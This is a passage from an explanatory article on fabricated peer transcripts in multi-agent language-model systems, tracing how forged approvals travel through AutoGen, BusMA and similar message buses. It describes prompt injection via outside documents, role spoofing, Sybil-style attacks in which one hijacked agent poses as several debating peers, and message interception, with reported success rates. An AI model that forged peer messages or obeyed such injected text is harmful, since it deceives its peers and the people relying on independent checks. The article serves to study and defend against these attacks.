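# Fabricated peer transcripts and shared message buses in multi-agent language-model systems

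## How agents read one another's messages

A fabricated peer transcript is a text that attributes answers or approvals to several AI agents that never gave them. It can do harm wherever language models work together and read one another's output. A model that reads the transcript may drop its own correct answer for the one its peers seem to share, and a program that counts approvals may include some that no agent gave. OWASP (2025), a foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, lists insecure communication between agents among the ten main risks of agentic applications and gives spoofed messages as its example.

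In this field, an *agent* is a language model with a role, instructions and often some tools, which acts by producing text or calling those tools. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) defines an agentic system as one that takes in material from its surroundings, plans over several steps, calls tools or runs code, and updates its memory with the results. This excludes chatbots that only converse. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes a multi-agent architecture as one that adds communication between the agents and, optionally, an agent that coordinates the rest. The coordinator, called the *orchestrator*, is a program or model that assigns work, routes messages and often writes the final answer.

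Agents can write to one another directly, or they can share a *message bus*, which here means any channel, pool, board or state object that several agents read and write. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) models each agent by the set of agents it can receive messages from and the set it can send messages to. On a fully shared bus, both sets contain every agent. The designer then does not have to work out in advance which agents will need which information, but one false message can reach every agent that reads the bus.

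### One sequence of tokens

Apart from its training, a model's only source of information about a task is its *context*, the text it reads before it answers. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for developers who call the company's Claude models, explains that the service keeps nothing between requests by default, so the caller sends the whole conversation each time. The developer can write earlier "assistant" messages that Claude never produced. The label shows which role the caller assigned to the text, not who wrote it, and the model has no separate memory of the conversation to check it against.

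The model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The sequence contains system instructions, the user's request, web pages, tool results and messages from peers, and the software inserts role markers to show where each part begins. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists five standard roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, the assistant's answer, and tool output. A system instruction outranks a user's request, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as commands. None of the five roles stands for another agent, so a peer's message has to go under a role meant for something else, such as user or tool output, and the peer's name often appears only as words inside the message.

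Ye and colleagues measured how much the markers influence a model's reading of text. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the five markers in turn, then trained a simple classifier to identify which marker surrounded a given token from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect on the activations. They then took 200 real conversations and put user-style text under the tool marker. Across four models, the classifier assigned this text to the user with a probability of 76–88% and to the tool with a probability of at most 20%, which indicates that the marker did not govern how the models read it.

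Simply claiming that text came from the user also worked. The same researchers hid one fixed command in a web page and wrapped it in 212 different framings. They ranked the framings by an internal score of how strongly the model registered the command as user text. Framings that simply declared the text to be the user's made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5%. In 1,000 trials, the agent carried out the command in 2% of those with the lowest scores and 70% of those with the highest. This correlation could have other causes, but a separate experiment also suggests that how the model registers a text's source affects whether an attack succeeds. When the researchers rephrased forged reasoning to remove the model's characteristic style while keeping the argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

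The classifier behind these results has no category for peers, so going from "this is from the user" to "this is from the checker" is an inference, though a natural one. The four models probed also have only 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) provides newer evidence on that question. It reports that attacks imitating both a role's style and the markers around it worked on every model tested. Tool output could pass for the user's words or for a whole conversation, and in tests with tool-using agents the impersonation worked more than 95% of the time on several models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. In a small training experiment, a model trained to resist imitated style became more susceptible to imitated markers, which suggests that training can reduce one weakness while making another worse.

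A database can keep instructions separate from data by accepting a query and a value separately, so that it never executes the value, whatever words the value contains. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in the post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such separation and that "there is only ever 'next token'". Role markers are an attempt to add the separation to a technology that lacks it. They change which outputs are likely, often usefully, but they do not establish who wrote the text between them.

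An *authenticated sender* is the identity that the software attaches to a message and can verify. A *text label* is a name inside the message, which any writer can type. A sender field in the metadata is also only a text label if the writer can fill it in at will. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes attackers who manipulate metadata fields that dashboards and agent protocols treat as authoritative.

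### An invoice and two approvals

Suppose a company uses three agents to decide whether to pay an invoice. The *reader* summarises invoices and letters from outside the company. The *checker* compares the amount and the bank details with the purchase order. The *accountant* confirms that the money is in the budget and that nobody has already paid the bill. All three post to one message bus, and the orchestrator, also a language model, releases the payment once it finds approvals from both the checker and the accountant.

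The reader posts its summary of a new invoice. Two more entries appear below the summary, in the format the other agents normally use, showing approvals from the checker and the accountant. Neither agent has looked at the invoice yet. The orchestrator reads the bus as text, finds the two approvals it was waiting for, and pays the invoice.

The software correctly recorded the reader as the sender of this message, so a check on the sender's identity would pass. But the text attributes two decisions to agents that never made them. OWASP describes similar cases, including an attacker who forges consensus messages and a rogue agent that impersonates a financial approval AI to inject fraudulent transactions. OWASP presents these as planning scenarios for designers, not reports of actual thefts.

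### What counts as a fabricated transcript

Let *L* be the complete log of pairs (*a*, *m*) in which agent *a* produced message *m*. A model reads a peer transcript as a list of pairs, each containing a name and a text. The transcript is fabricated if at least one of its pairs is missing from *L* and is not based on any real message from the named agent. This holds whether or not *m* is true. Even if the invoice is in order and both agents would have approved it, the two approvals are still fabrications, because the company wanted two independent checks and received none.

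Prompt injection is a related attack that often occurs alongside transcript fabrication. In the narrow sense, it means text in a model's input that gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the screening model to approve it. In the invoice case, a hidden instruction for the reader to post two approvals would be an injection. The post itself only asserts that two colleagues agree, so a filter that searches the bus for suspicious commands would find none. Ye and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any low-authority text that takes on the authority of a higher role. By that definition, some false transcripts are also injections.

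Agents can send one another instructions as well as claims, and *Prompt Infection* (2024) showed that one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) draws on that work for a general rule that one agent's message should remain a bounded contribution and not become an unverified control signal for the others. The rule also covers false approvals, because an approval in the invoice system is worded as a statement but acts as a control signal by releasing money.

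Tampering alters a message that an agent actually sent. If someone changes the accountant's "reject" to "approve" on its way to the orchestrator, comparing the sent and received copies would expose the change. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) studies attacks of this sort and notes that channels between agents often lack strong guarantees of authentication and integrity. A fabricated approval has no original to compare it with, so an investigator has to notice that the log holds no run of the checker at the relevant time. The distinction blurs when an attacker replaces every word of a real message, which in effect creates a new one.

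An honest agent can also mislead its peers without any attacker. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) calls this a communication hallucination, in which agents appear to exchange meaningful information but the information is inaccurate. In a financial example from OWASP, one agent mistakes an anomalous transaction for a legitimate one, and later agents validate the error and act on it. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) argues that a local error can grow into false consensus as more agents repeat it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a real message from an earlier agent overrode up to 32% of the answers that a later agent would otherwise have got right.

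A mistaken approval and a forged one can contain exactly the same text when they reach the orchestrator, but the log attributes only the mistaken one to the right agent. An accountant agent that misreads the budget has still examined the invoice and made the judgement recorded under its name. A forged approval records a judgement the accountant never made. Proof of authorship would expose the forgery but not the mistake. Checking the invoice again could catch either, provided that the payment is improper.

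### Where the attacker stands

Surveys sort these attacks in several ways. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, groups them by the component under attack: identity and discovery, communication, orchestration, memory, or tools. For false transcripts, a more useful grouping is by what the attacker can write and where. Four such positions cover the cases relevant here.

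The attacker may control or steer an agent that already belongs to the system. Such a *compromised agent* has a valid identity and a legitimate right to post, so its access looks normal. The attacker may have supplied the agent itself. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* describes an attacker who first supplies a benign and useful agent and then exploits the trust it has earned.

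An outsider may instead have write access to the bus, perhaps through a leaked key or because anyone can post to it. This is more likely in systems that join agents from several organisations. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, say that such collaboration greatly enlarges the attack surface, and they list agent spoofing among the risks. The outsider can put the checker's name on a message. If agents find one another through a directory, the outsider can also register an agent whose name differs from a real agent's by one letter.

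An interceptor sits between sender and receiver. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* named this position Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker reads an agent's traffic and inserts or alters messages without changing the agents themselves. Of the four attackers, this one can tamper with messages most easily. It can also withhold them, so the receiver could get a forged approval without seeing the accountant's real objection.

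The least privileged attacker is someone who controls a document that an agent will read. This attacker may have no account, no key and no place on the network. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulates attackers who combine this position with that of a hostile participant. Its "fabricators" spread false claims both in messages and in articles that other agents find by search. A document can state a falsehood, for instance that several experts agree, and leave the agent to repeat it. It can also carry an injection that takes over the agent's output, which gives the outside attacker a compromised agent within the system.

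The invoice case follows that second route. A dishonest supplier writes a document that causes the agent reading it to write the two approvals to the bus. Kong and colleagues divide agent communication into exchanges with users, with other agents and with the environment. In their classification, this attack enters from the environment and does its damage between agents. The supplier needs no password, because the one agent whose job is to open mail from strangers can also write to the place where the orchestrator looks for approvals.

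## How a shared message bus delivers an unverified message

In the invoice case, the reader has posted two approvals that nobody gave. Before the orchestrator decides to pay, an agent writes such a message, the framework attaches metadata, the bus stores the message, a routing rule selects the recipients, and the framework turns the message into prompt text for each recipient's model. The software in the designs below checks formats, addresses and the length of names along the way, but not whether the checker and the accountant approved anything. A model reading the bus therefore depends on a reliable record of who wrote each message, and that record helps only if it is included in the prompt.

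AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for building multi-agent systems, is a useful example for tracing a message because its documentation and code cover all five steps. Microsoft now recommends a successor, the Microsoft Agent Framework, for new projects. That framework's Python package for coordinating agents has reached version 1.0.0, and Microsoft describes the framework's group chat as stable in both Python and .NET.

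### Two names for one writer

AutoGen agents can communicate only through messages, which are delivered by a *runtime*, the program that hosts the agents. In Microsoft's developer guide *Message and Communication*, a message is a small data object whose fields the developer defines. The example messages have a field for the content and a field called *source* for the writer's name. Developers can build the object with Pydantic, a Python library that checks whether each field holds the right type of data. It would reject a list of numbers in the *source* field but accept the word "checker" from any sender.

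The runtime supplies a second sender identity when it delivers a message. The receiving agent gets a *message context* along with the message, and Microsoft's *Class MessageContext* lists the sender and topic as parts of that context. The AutoGen documentation on Mintlify, a hosting service, defines this *sender* as the agent that sent the message, or as empty if the message came from outside. It is the closest thing in AutoGen to an authenticated sender because the writer does not type it into the message. Code with full access to the runtime's process could still interfere with it.

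Developers can use either identity, and the guide's example of sorting messages by sender uses the weaker one, the message's *source* label. An agent has separate handlers for messages whose *source* begins with "user1" and those whose *source* begins with "user2". A test script registers only this agent and sends it four messages, two under each label. No agent called user1 or user2 exists, but the handlers greet both by name. By the definition on Mintlify, the runtime's sender would have been empty for all four messages. Microsoft says developers can use the context's sender instead, if it is available. The example is a tutorial, not a security design, but a developer who copied it would be treating a text label as proof of identity.

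Ordinary code, rather than a language model, may set a message's *source* field. In an early version of Microsoft's *Group Chat*, a sample program for AutoGen, writer, illustrator and editor agents produce a children's story. Models generate the writer's and the editor's text and the illustrator's image, and ordinary code then sets *source* to "Writer", "Illustrator" or "Editor". A malicious document that takes over the writer's model can change the message's text, but the code still labels the message "Writer".

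An outsider who can run code against the runtime has more freedom than a compromised agent to choose the name in *source*. The messaging guide shows that a program can publish to a topic without creating an agent, and such a program can put any name there.

The difference matters in the story-writing program, where the group chat manager ends the conversation once the editor approves the draft. The manager checks for a message whose *source* is "Editor" and whose content includes the word "APPROVE". The function that runs this check also receives the runtime's sender in the message context, but the check does not use it. An injected writer cannot end the conversation by writing that the editor has approved, because the *source* is still "Writer", but an outside program can end it by publishing the word under the editor's name.

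The guide to group chat in Microsoft's newer Agent Framework contains a similar example. A custom manager stops the conversation when the last message has the approver's name as its author and contains "approve" in upper or lower case. Checking the author's name would prevent another agent from giving approval in the body of its own message. But "I cannot approve this" and "I disapprove" would both pass the text check, so if ending the conversation released a payment, the approver's honest refusal could release it.

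### What the bus keeps, and who receives it

An AutoGen agent can send a message directly to one recipient, which requires the recipient's ID and allows a reply. It can also broadcast to a *topic*, a named channel. Microsoft's *Topic and Subscription* explains that the sender of a broadcast names only the topic, and the runtime delivers the message to the agents that subscribe to it.

Subscriptions determine which agents read a topic, but *Message and Communication* describes no permission that controls which agents may write to it. For systems where all agents talk to one another, the guide provides a default topic that every agent can publish and subscribe to. Microsoft's *Topic and Subscription Example Scenarios* states that every agent then receives every message on the topic.

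Broadcast also makes a false message harder to correct, because the runtime discards any value that a receiving agent returns. If the checker reads an approval it never gave, it cannot send the message back as invalid. It has to publish an objection, which the other agents weigh as one more message on the bus.

The group chat sample has no central store. Each agent keeps its own list of the conversation, so every recipient of a broadcast stores a copy. The lists hold messages in the format that AutoGen passes to a language model. This format has fields for the content and the *source*, but not for the runtime's sender, which is the stronger of the two identities. The sender is therefore missing from the agents' histories before anyone builds a prompt, and an investigator would need records kept outside those histories to find out which agent actually sent a message.

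In agents with long-term memory, a stored message can also affect the agent after the conversation ends. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) surveys OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that run continuously on a user's device or in the cloud. Its gateway authenticates connections and verifies signatures. Recent conversations typically go into a local database, and lasting knowledge goes into a store that the agent can search by meaning. Wang and colleagues warn that harmful content in these stores can keep influencing an agent's plans long after its original source has disappeared. A signature check at the gateway does not prevent this if the system stores only the words, without a record of who sent them.

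### Turning the record into a prompt

The last step determines what information about a message's origin reaches the model. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.models.openai._openai_client* shows this step in AutoGen 0.4.7, in the component that connects agents to OpenAI's models. The function that converts a peer's message checks that the name in the *source* field contains only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens and has no more than 64 characters. It then places the content under the "user" role and passes the name to OpenAI in a separate field. An optional setting, off by default, also writes the name into the body, followed by "said:".

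This conversion ignores the sender that the runtime recorded. Let a message be (*b*, *n*, *s*), where *b* is its body, *n* the name in the *source* field and *s* the authenticated sender recorded by the runtime. The client produces a prompt entry *f*(*b*, *n*). If the real checker and an impostor publish the same words under the name "checker", the values of *s* differ but the entries are identical, so even a more capable model could not recover the sender from the prompt.

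The same conversion puts the user and the agents under one role. In the group chat sample, the person's request for a story and the agents' answers are all published as user messages, the request with the *source* "User" and the answers with the agents' own names. The model can tell another agent's opinion from the user's request only by the name and the wording. The client also logs each call to the model, with the prompt, the response and, if available, the ID of the agent that made the call. The entry for the call in which the reader's model produced the two approvals would therefore identify their author. The client does not add this log to later prompts, so the log can help an investigator but not the model that decides on the payment.

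Some model providers do not accept a separate name field, so frameworks often write the name into the message text instead. AG2, a project that grew out of an early version of AutoGen, has an optional function for this, and AG2's example puts the agent's name and the word "said" at the start of the message. LangChain's LangGraph framework has a Supervisor package for systems in which one agent directs others. The package's *add_inline_agent_name* function wraps the name and the content in XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets that mark where each part begins and ends. These additions help a model follow a conversation with several speakers, but they also turn the name into text that any writer can reproduce.

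How closely a writer can imitate another agent depends on what separates one message from the next. In one conversation, the reader summarises the invoice, then the checker and the accountant each send a message approving it. In another, the reader sends the only message, which contains the summary and two passages that begin "checker said:" and "accountant said:". If the software joins messages into one string using the same labels, both conversations can produce the same string, and no model could determine from the string whether three agents wrote it or one.

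AutoGen 0.4.7 sends each message as a separate item with its own role and name instead of joining them in this way, so both false approvals stay inside the reader's item. The prompt therefore retains a trace of the forgery that a model could use. Models may not do so reliably, because imitated wording and role markers can mislead them about where a passage came from. XML tags have a similar weakness unless the software neutralises any tags already in the content.

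### A bus that verifies the receiver

*BusMA* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a research design that keeps stricter records. The system has *workers*, each with tools such as web search or code execution, and a *Chair*, which coordinates them and writes the final answer but has no tools. When the system starts, the bus registers every agent and assigns it a unique address. To contact another agent, a worker names the receiver and writes a message. The bus extracts the receiver's name and checks it against the registry. It then labels the message with a unique identifier, a sequence number and the sender, and puts it in the receiver's queue.

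The registry check therefore applies to the receiver. The bus attaches the sender's identity, but Peng and colleagues describe no step that verifies it. This may be harmless within a single program. The Chair's prompts for calling another agent have fields for a receiver and a message but not a sender, so the bus presumably takes the sender's identity from the agent it has just run. If so, a worker's model could not change it by writing a different name in its message. If the agents ran on different machines or belonged to different companies, the bus would need proof of who was calling, which the design does not specify.

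Even a correct sender record may have little effect on the Chair's decision. The Chair's instructions contain a single placeholder for all the other agents' responses, and the published prompts do not specify how the software separates the responses or whether it prints the recorded sender. For the final answer, the instructions place the collected material under a heading that calls it "facts and results", so a claim from one worker's message reaches the Chair labelled as fact.

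One question in the BusMA experiments was which of several molecules has a particular kind of symmetry. The agent with web search wrongly attributed the symmetry to triisopropyl borate and only speculated about the correct molecule. The Chair had no search tool, could not verify the claim and chose the wrong answer, which the other agent had presented with more confidence. This was an honest mistake, not a forgery, and the bus had recorded the right author. A forged message would also exploit the Chair's lack of an independent way to check what it reads.

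Designers have good reasons to let agents talk to one another despite this risk. Peng and colleagues tested BusMA on 12 sets of 200 questions each, covering images, mathematics and general knowledge. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model, BusMA answered 76.3% correctly on average, compared with 70.5% for a single agent with the same tools. On three of the sets, they also tested a version in which a manager assigned all the work and the workers could not contact one another, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 7 percentage points. The manager's instructions also changed in that version, so the drop does not isolate the effect of peer messages. The tests included no attacker, and most tasks involved only two or three agents. Still, a company that removes its message bus for security may lose some accuracy.

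### Who can write by default

The designs differ more in who can write messages than in what they verify. The table describes each design and gives its version or year where the source states it.

| Design | Can any agent write to the others? | Who reads the message? |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen core, default topic | Yes, and so can a program with access to the runtime | Every other subscriber |
| AutoGen core, custom topics | Configuration decides who receives messages; the guide describes no limit on publishing | The subscribers to that topic |
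| AG2 group chat | When the manager selects it to speak | All the other agents |
| Agent Framework group chat, 1.0 | When the orchestrator selects it to speak | All the other agents |
| BusMA, 2026 | Yes, to any registered colleague it can access | The named receiver, and the Chair once a worker contacts it |
| CrewAI with a central orchestrator, 2025 | No | The orchestrator |

Turn-taking in a group chat limits when an agent can write, but not which agents receive its message. In the Agent Framework, each agent has its own session, and after every turn the orchestrator broadcasts the reply to all the other agents so that their histories match. AG2's *GroupChat* describes the same pattern, with a manager that selects a speaker and passes the reply on. An agent that has read an injected prompt has to wait for its turn, but its reply then goes to all the other agents.

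The limit also depends on how the developer enforces it. In the older AutoGen sample, the manager sends the next agent a request to speak, and that agent then publishes to the shared topic. When a message arrives, the manager checks for the editor's approval, adds one to the round count and invites the next speaker. It does not check whether the message answers a request it sent. A message published out of turn would go to every participant and advance the conversation like a legitimate contribution.

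CrewAI, another open-source framework, can be set up so that agents never write to one another directly. Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, compared such a system with one built in AutoGen. They built a fictional university information service in each framework, using seven agents with the same roles and data access. In the AutoGen version, agents handed control to one another, and each recipient got the complete conversation history. In the CrewAI version, an orchestrator assigned every task and collected every result.

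In tests by Nguyen and Husain, the centralised CrewAI system refused fewer attacks than the AutoGen system, even though all its messages pass through one point where software could inspect them. They ran 13 attack scenarios with five different models in each framework. Out of 65 tests each, the CrewAI system refused 20 (30.8%) and the AutoGen system refused 34 (52.3%). They also cite earlier research in which attacks succeeded in 73.5% of trials on centralised systems and 62.6% of trials on distributed ones. They attribute the risk to the orchestrator being a single point of failure, since an attacker who controls it can assign malicious tasks to every other agent.

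These figures are weak evidence about false peer messages, because none of the 13 scenarios involved one. Most were attempts to extract the agents' instructions or lists of tools, and the rest were mainly attempts to reach internal network addresses, misuse code execution or manipulate a database. The researchers describe one scenario, a request for student data, as legitimate and included it as a baseline, so refusing it would not clearly be a success. Attacks also did not always work when a model didn't refuse, because some models invented a plausible result without carrying out the request. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and each combination of scenario, model and framework ran only once. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that sending everything through an orchestrator does not protect a system if the orchestrator accepts whatever it receives.

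### The invoice on two kinds of bus

Suppose the company builds its payment system on AutoGen's default topic. The reader's model writes a summary of the invoice and adds the two approvals. Ordinary code correctly sets the *source* to "reader", and the runtime correctly records the reader as the sender. The runtime then delivers the message to the checker, the accountant and the orchestrator, and each adds it to its own history.

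The reader agent's message reaches the accountant, the checker and the orchestrator, and it contains forged approvals of the invoice from both the accountant and the checker. Neither of those two agents has begun its own work, so each starts with a false report that the other has approved the invoice, along with an approval in its own name. If either then approves because of that report, the bus will hold a genuine approval based on a forged one. The orchestrator can be misled even before that happens, because the first message already contains both approvals and only the boundary of that message shows that they came from the reader agent.

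Broadcasting the message does give the honest agents a chance to object. The accountant's history contains everything it has written, which includes no approval of this invoice. If the accountant compared the message with its own earlier answers, it could report the contradiction. To stop the payment, the objection would have to reach the orchestrator in time, and the orchestrator would have to give it more weight than the two approvals.

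Now suppose the company uses BusMA, with the Chair as orchestrator. The reader has to choose a receiver. If it writes to the checker, the bus confirms that the checker exists, records the reader as the sender and puts the message in the checker's queue. The accountant and the Chair receive nothing at this stage. The false claim reaches fewer agents, but the checker also has less to compare it with. Only the Chair can open the shared history, so the checker cannot search it to see whether the accountant has posted anything.

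The reader could also write directly to the Chair, and the routing rules as Peng and colleagues describe them would allow it. The bus would deliver the message and give the Chair access to the shared history, which would contain an entry from the reader but none from the checker or the accountant. A short program that counted approvals by recorded sender would find zero and withhold the payment. But the Chair is a language model that reads the history as text, and both approvals appear in the reader's entry. The accountant never sees the message, so it cannot object to the approval written in its name.

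## How one writer can pose as several peers

In the invoice case, the bus records one sender for the reader's message, but a model reading the text may attribute it to three. An attacker can exploit that difference wherever a system treats agreement among agents as evidence. The most direct test of this comes from *multi-agent debate*, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

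### Several answers in one message

Cui and Du (2025), in *MAD-SPEAR*, attacked such debates by taking over one agent and making it speak for several. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, CV or social media post that the agent will read. The agent is told to disregard its peers, reason through the question in a set format and finish with a wrong result. It then writes this answer several times in one message, introducing each repeat with the phrase that the debate software normally uses to introduce another agent's solution. Cui and Du call the invented peers *Sybil agents*, after the Sybil attack on computer networks, in which one machine registers under many identities to gain extra influence.

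In the next round, the software passes this message to the honest agents along with the real answers. The honest agents see what appear to be several solutions with the same result. The reasoning omits the last steps of the calculation, where a reader would most easily find the error. The message ends by claiming that many other highly regarded agents have reached the same answer with complete confidence. If an honest agent accepts this answer, it posts it under its own identity, and the wrong answer then has some real support.

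An ordinary Sybil attack would have to add extra agents to the debate. Each participant reads a fixed number of responses, so the false agents' messages would compete with honest ones to be read. An attacker can avoid this limit by putting several answers into one response. Cui and Du also expect conventional Sybil defences to be largely ineffective, because there are no extra agents to detect.

The Sybil agents in this attack have no names, so a program cannot check them against a log, as it could with the approvals in the invoice case. It could still detect that a debate among four agents seems to contain six answers.

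### Counting the two sides

Cui and Du describe the balance of a debate with a *tolerance factor*, *e*, which is the number of agents that answer correctly minus the number that answer wrongly or otherwise malfunction. They count the agents' first answers, before any agent has read the others'.

In a debate among six agents where the attacker controls one and the other five answer correctly, *e* = 5 − 1 = 4. If the compromised agent invents five Sybil identities, the wrong side appears to have six members, and *e* = 5 − 6 = −1. The five honest agents still hold the right answer at this point, but each now reads a transcript in which the majority disagrees with them.

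More generally, let *N* be the number of agents, *t* the number that the attacker controls and *L* the number of Sybil identities. If every honest agent starts with the right answer, then

*e* = (*N* − *t*) − (*t* + *L*) = *N* − 2*t* − *L*.

The apparent majority is wrong when *L* exceeds *N* − 2*t*. Sybil identities let an attacker create a wrong majority by controlling one of the six agents instead of four, since adding each further "peer" only requires writing another answer.

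Cui and Du allow their attacker to control fewer than a third of the agents. The limit comes from distributed computing, where a network of *N* machines can reach agreement despite *f* malicious ones if *N* is at least 3*f* + 1. That guarantee assumes that no machine can vote more than once. The assumption fails in a debate where one message can contain many apparent votes, so keeping compromised agents below a third of the total offers no similar protection.

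The tolerance factor gives every answer the same weight, and it does not predict when a model will change its answer. Cui and Du describe their attack as pushing *e* below zero, but their main test had four agents, one of them compromised, and two Sybil identities. If the three honest agents began with the right answer, *e* was 3 − 3 = 0, a tie. Accuracy still fell sharply. Some honest agents may have been wrong from the start, or a tie may have been enough to sway them. The closing claim about other confident agents may also have contributed, but the formula does not count it because it adds no separate answers.

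### What happened in the debates

The main test used DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from May 2025, and moonshot-v1-32k, a conventional model that does not produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. The compromised agent ran on DeepSeek. The questions included four levels of GSM-Ranges, a set of math word problems with numbers of very different sizes, and a set of logical fallacy questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models.

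After three rounds, accuracy on one level of the mathematics problems was 100% without the attack and 26.67% with it. On the logical fallacies, accuracy was 86.67% without the attack and 46.67% with it. Cui and Du also compared their Sybil attack with an older attack that tells an agent to keep repeating its last action. Across the two easiest levels, the older attack produced wrong answers 6.67% of the time and the Sybil attack 56.66%. They counted every wrong answer as a success for the attacker, whether or not it was the one the attacker had planted.

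A fourth round of debate on the easiest level did not help the agents recover, and accuracy ended lower than after three rounds. Debates on the two easiest levels also grew from an average of about 27,000 tokens of output to 85,000. Some of the increase came from the repeated answers, and some from honest agents that kept rechecking their work after reading them.

The tests were probably small. The accuracy figures above are all multiples of one-fifteenth, as they would be with 15 questions per set. If so, the largest drop was from 15 correct answers to four. That would still be a large effect, but the exact percentages would mean little.

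A larger problem is that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the invented peers, because Cui and Du did not include a debate in which the same compromised agent gave its wrong answer once, without copies or claims of outside support. The attack took over a DeepSeek agent, and mixed debates were far more accurate than debates among moonshot agents alone, so losing that agent's honest help could have reduced accuracy by itself.

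The attack did less damage when all the agents ran on the same model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, from 2024. Accuracy on logical fallacies fell from 94% to 78%, a loss of 16 percentage points, compared with 40 in the mixed debate. This fits the concern above, since taking over one of several equal agents removes less ability from the group, but the two tests also used different models.

Cui and Du then enlarged the mixed debate to six agents, still with one compromised, and found that the attack remained about as effective. They attribute this to the closing claim of wide support. If they are right, the attack depends only partly on the number of visible answers, and a model that counted the agents correctly could still be influenced by the claim. They also observed that reasoning models tended to keep their first answers when peers disagreed, while conventional models followed their peers more readily.

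### Misleading one agent instead

An attacker who can intercept messages needs fewer invented peers. Cui and Du propose combining the two methods by having an interceptor withhold *C* honest answers, which lowers *e* by a further *C*. In the six-agent example, withholding two honest answers leaves three, so three Sybil identities are enough to produce *e* = 3 − 4 = −1. The invented answers also make the gaps in the transcript less obvious.

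*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* describes Agent-in-the-Middle, an attack that uses only interception and needs no false majority. The attacker controls only the messages that reach one victim agent. It knows the system's task but not which models the agents use or how they are connected. The attacker uses a language model to read the intercepted messages, judge whether the last attempt brought the victim closer to the attacker's goal, and write a new instruction. The victim then writes its own reply and sends it to the other agents.

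The other agents therefore receive a message that the victim really wrote, and a log of the victim's output would show the right author. The false message exists only on the link to the victim. If all six agents in a debate start with the right answer, misleading one lowers *e* from 6 to 4, and the attack cannot lower it further unless the victim persuades others. The attack's success depends mainly on how much the final output relies on the victim.

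In one type of attack on multiple-choice questions, the attacker tried to move the answer four letters along the alphabet, for example from B to F, although the original options run only from A to D. On programming tasks, the attacker tried to add a function that lists the names of files in the users' directory. A second type of attack aimed to make the system refuse to help. The researchers did not test ordinary factual errors. Their success rates measure how often the system did what the attacker prescribed, so they are not comparable with the loss of accuracy in Cui and Du's debates.

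The main experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table gives the attack's success rates in AutoGen on biology questions from MMLU and programming problems from HumanEval.

| How the agents were connected | Shifted letter, biology | Refusal, biology | Added function, programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three agents | 93.1% | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Tree with two parents and four children | 40.7% | 93.7% | 90.4% |
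| Complete graph of three agents | 43.9% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| Random links among four agents | 51.5% | 89.2% | 82.6% |

In the chain, the victim was the second agent, and the third wrote the final answer using only what the second had passed on. In the complete graph, every agent could read every other agent's messages, and a separate model judged the whole discussion. The honest agents could object to an answer such as F. Objections helped much less against the added function, which did not interfere with the programming solution and so gave them less reason to object.

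The complete graph, in which all agents are connected, gave little protection when the attacker targeted the third and final speaker. The success rate for the shifted letter was 95.3%, compared with 43.9% when the attacker targeted the second speaker. The rate also depended on the attacker's wording. With the least persuasive of three prompts, it was 13.6% against the second speaker.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. The experimental set-up lists GPT-4o as the attacker's default model, but a later comparison gives 43.9% for an attacker running GPT-3.5-turbo and 57.9% for one running GPT-4o. The chain is much more vulnerable on either figure. For Camel, a second framework, two tables swap the results for the tree and the complete graph, so the tables do not show which was safer.

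The researchers also attacked two systems in which agents with different job titles develop software together. MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain, produced the attacker's function in 75.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the victim and the task. In ChatDev, the attack never worked through the chief executive or the chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases through the chief technology officer or the programmer. The researchers found that ChatDev fixes the goal and expected output of each phase, which leaves less room for an irrelevant instruction, and that only the chief technology officer and the programmer help write the code. An interceptor could also make smaller changes to real messages, which might be harder to notice.

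### How a false claim spreads

Once one agent believes a false message, its peers may adopt the claim without any further forgery. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this spread as a directed graph. An arrow runs from agent *j* to agent *i* if *j*'s output enters *i*'s context. For a single false claim, *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* relies on it at step *t*. At the next step, this becomes

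*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*))[1 − ∏(1 − *β* *s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product covers every agent *j* that *i* reads. Here *β* is the chance that a peer holding the claim passes it on in one round, and *δ* is the rate at which agents drop the claim. If *β* is 0.3, an agent that reads one misled peer adopts the claim with a probability of 0.3. If it reads three, the probability is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66.

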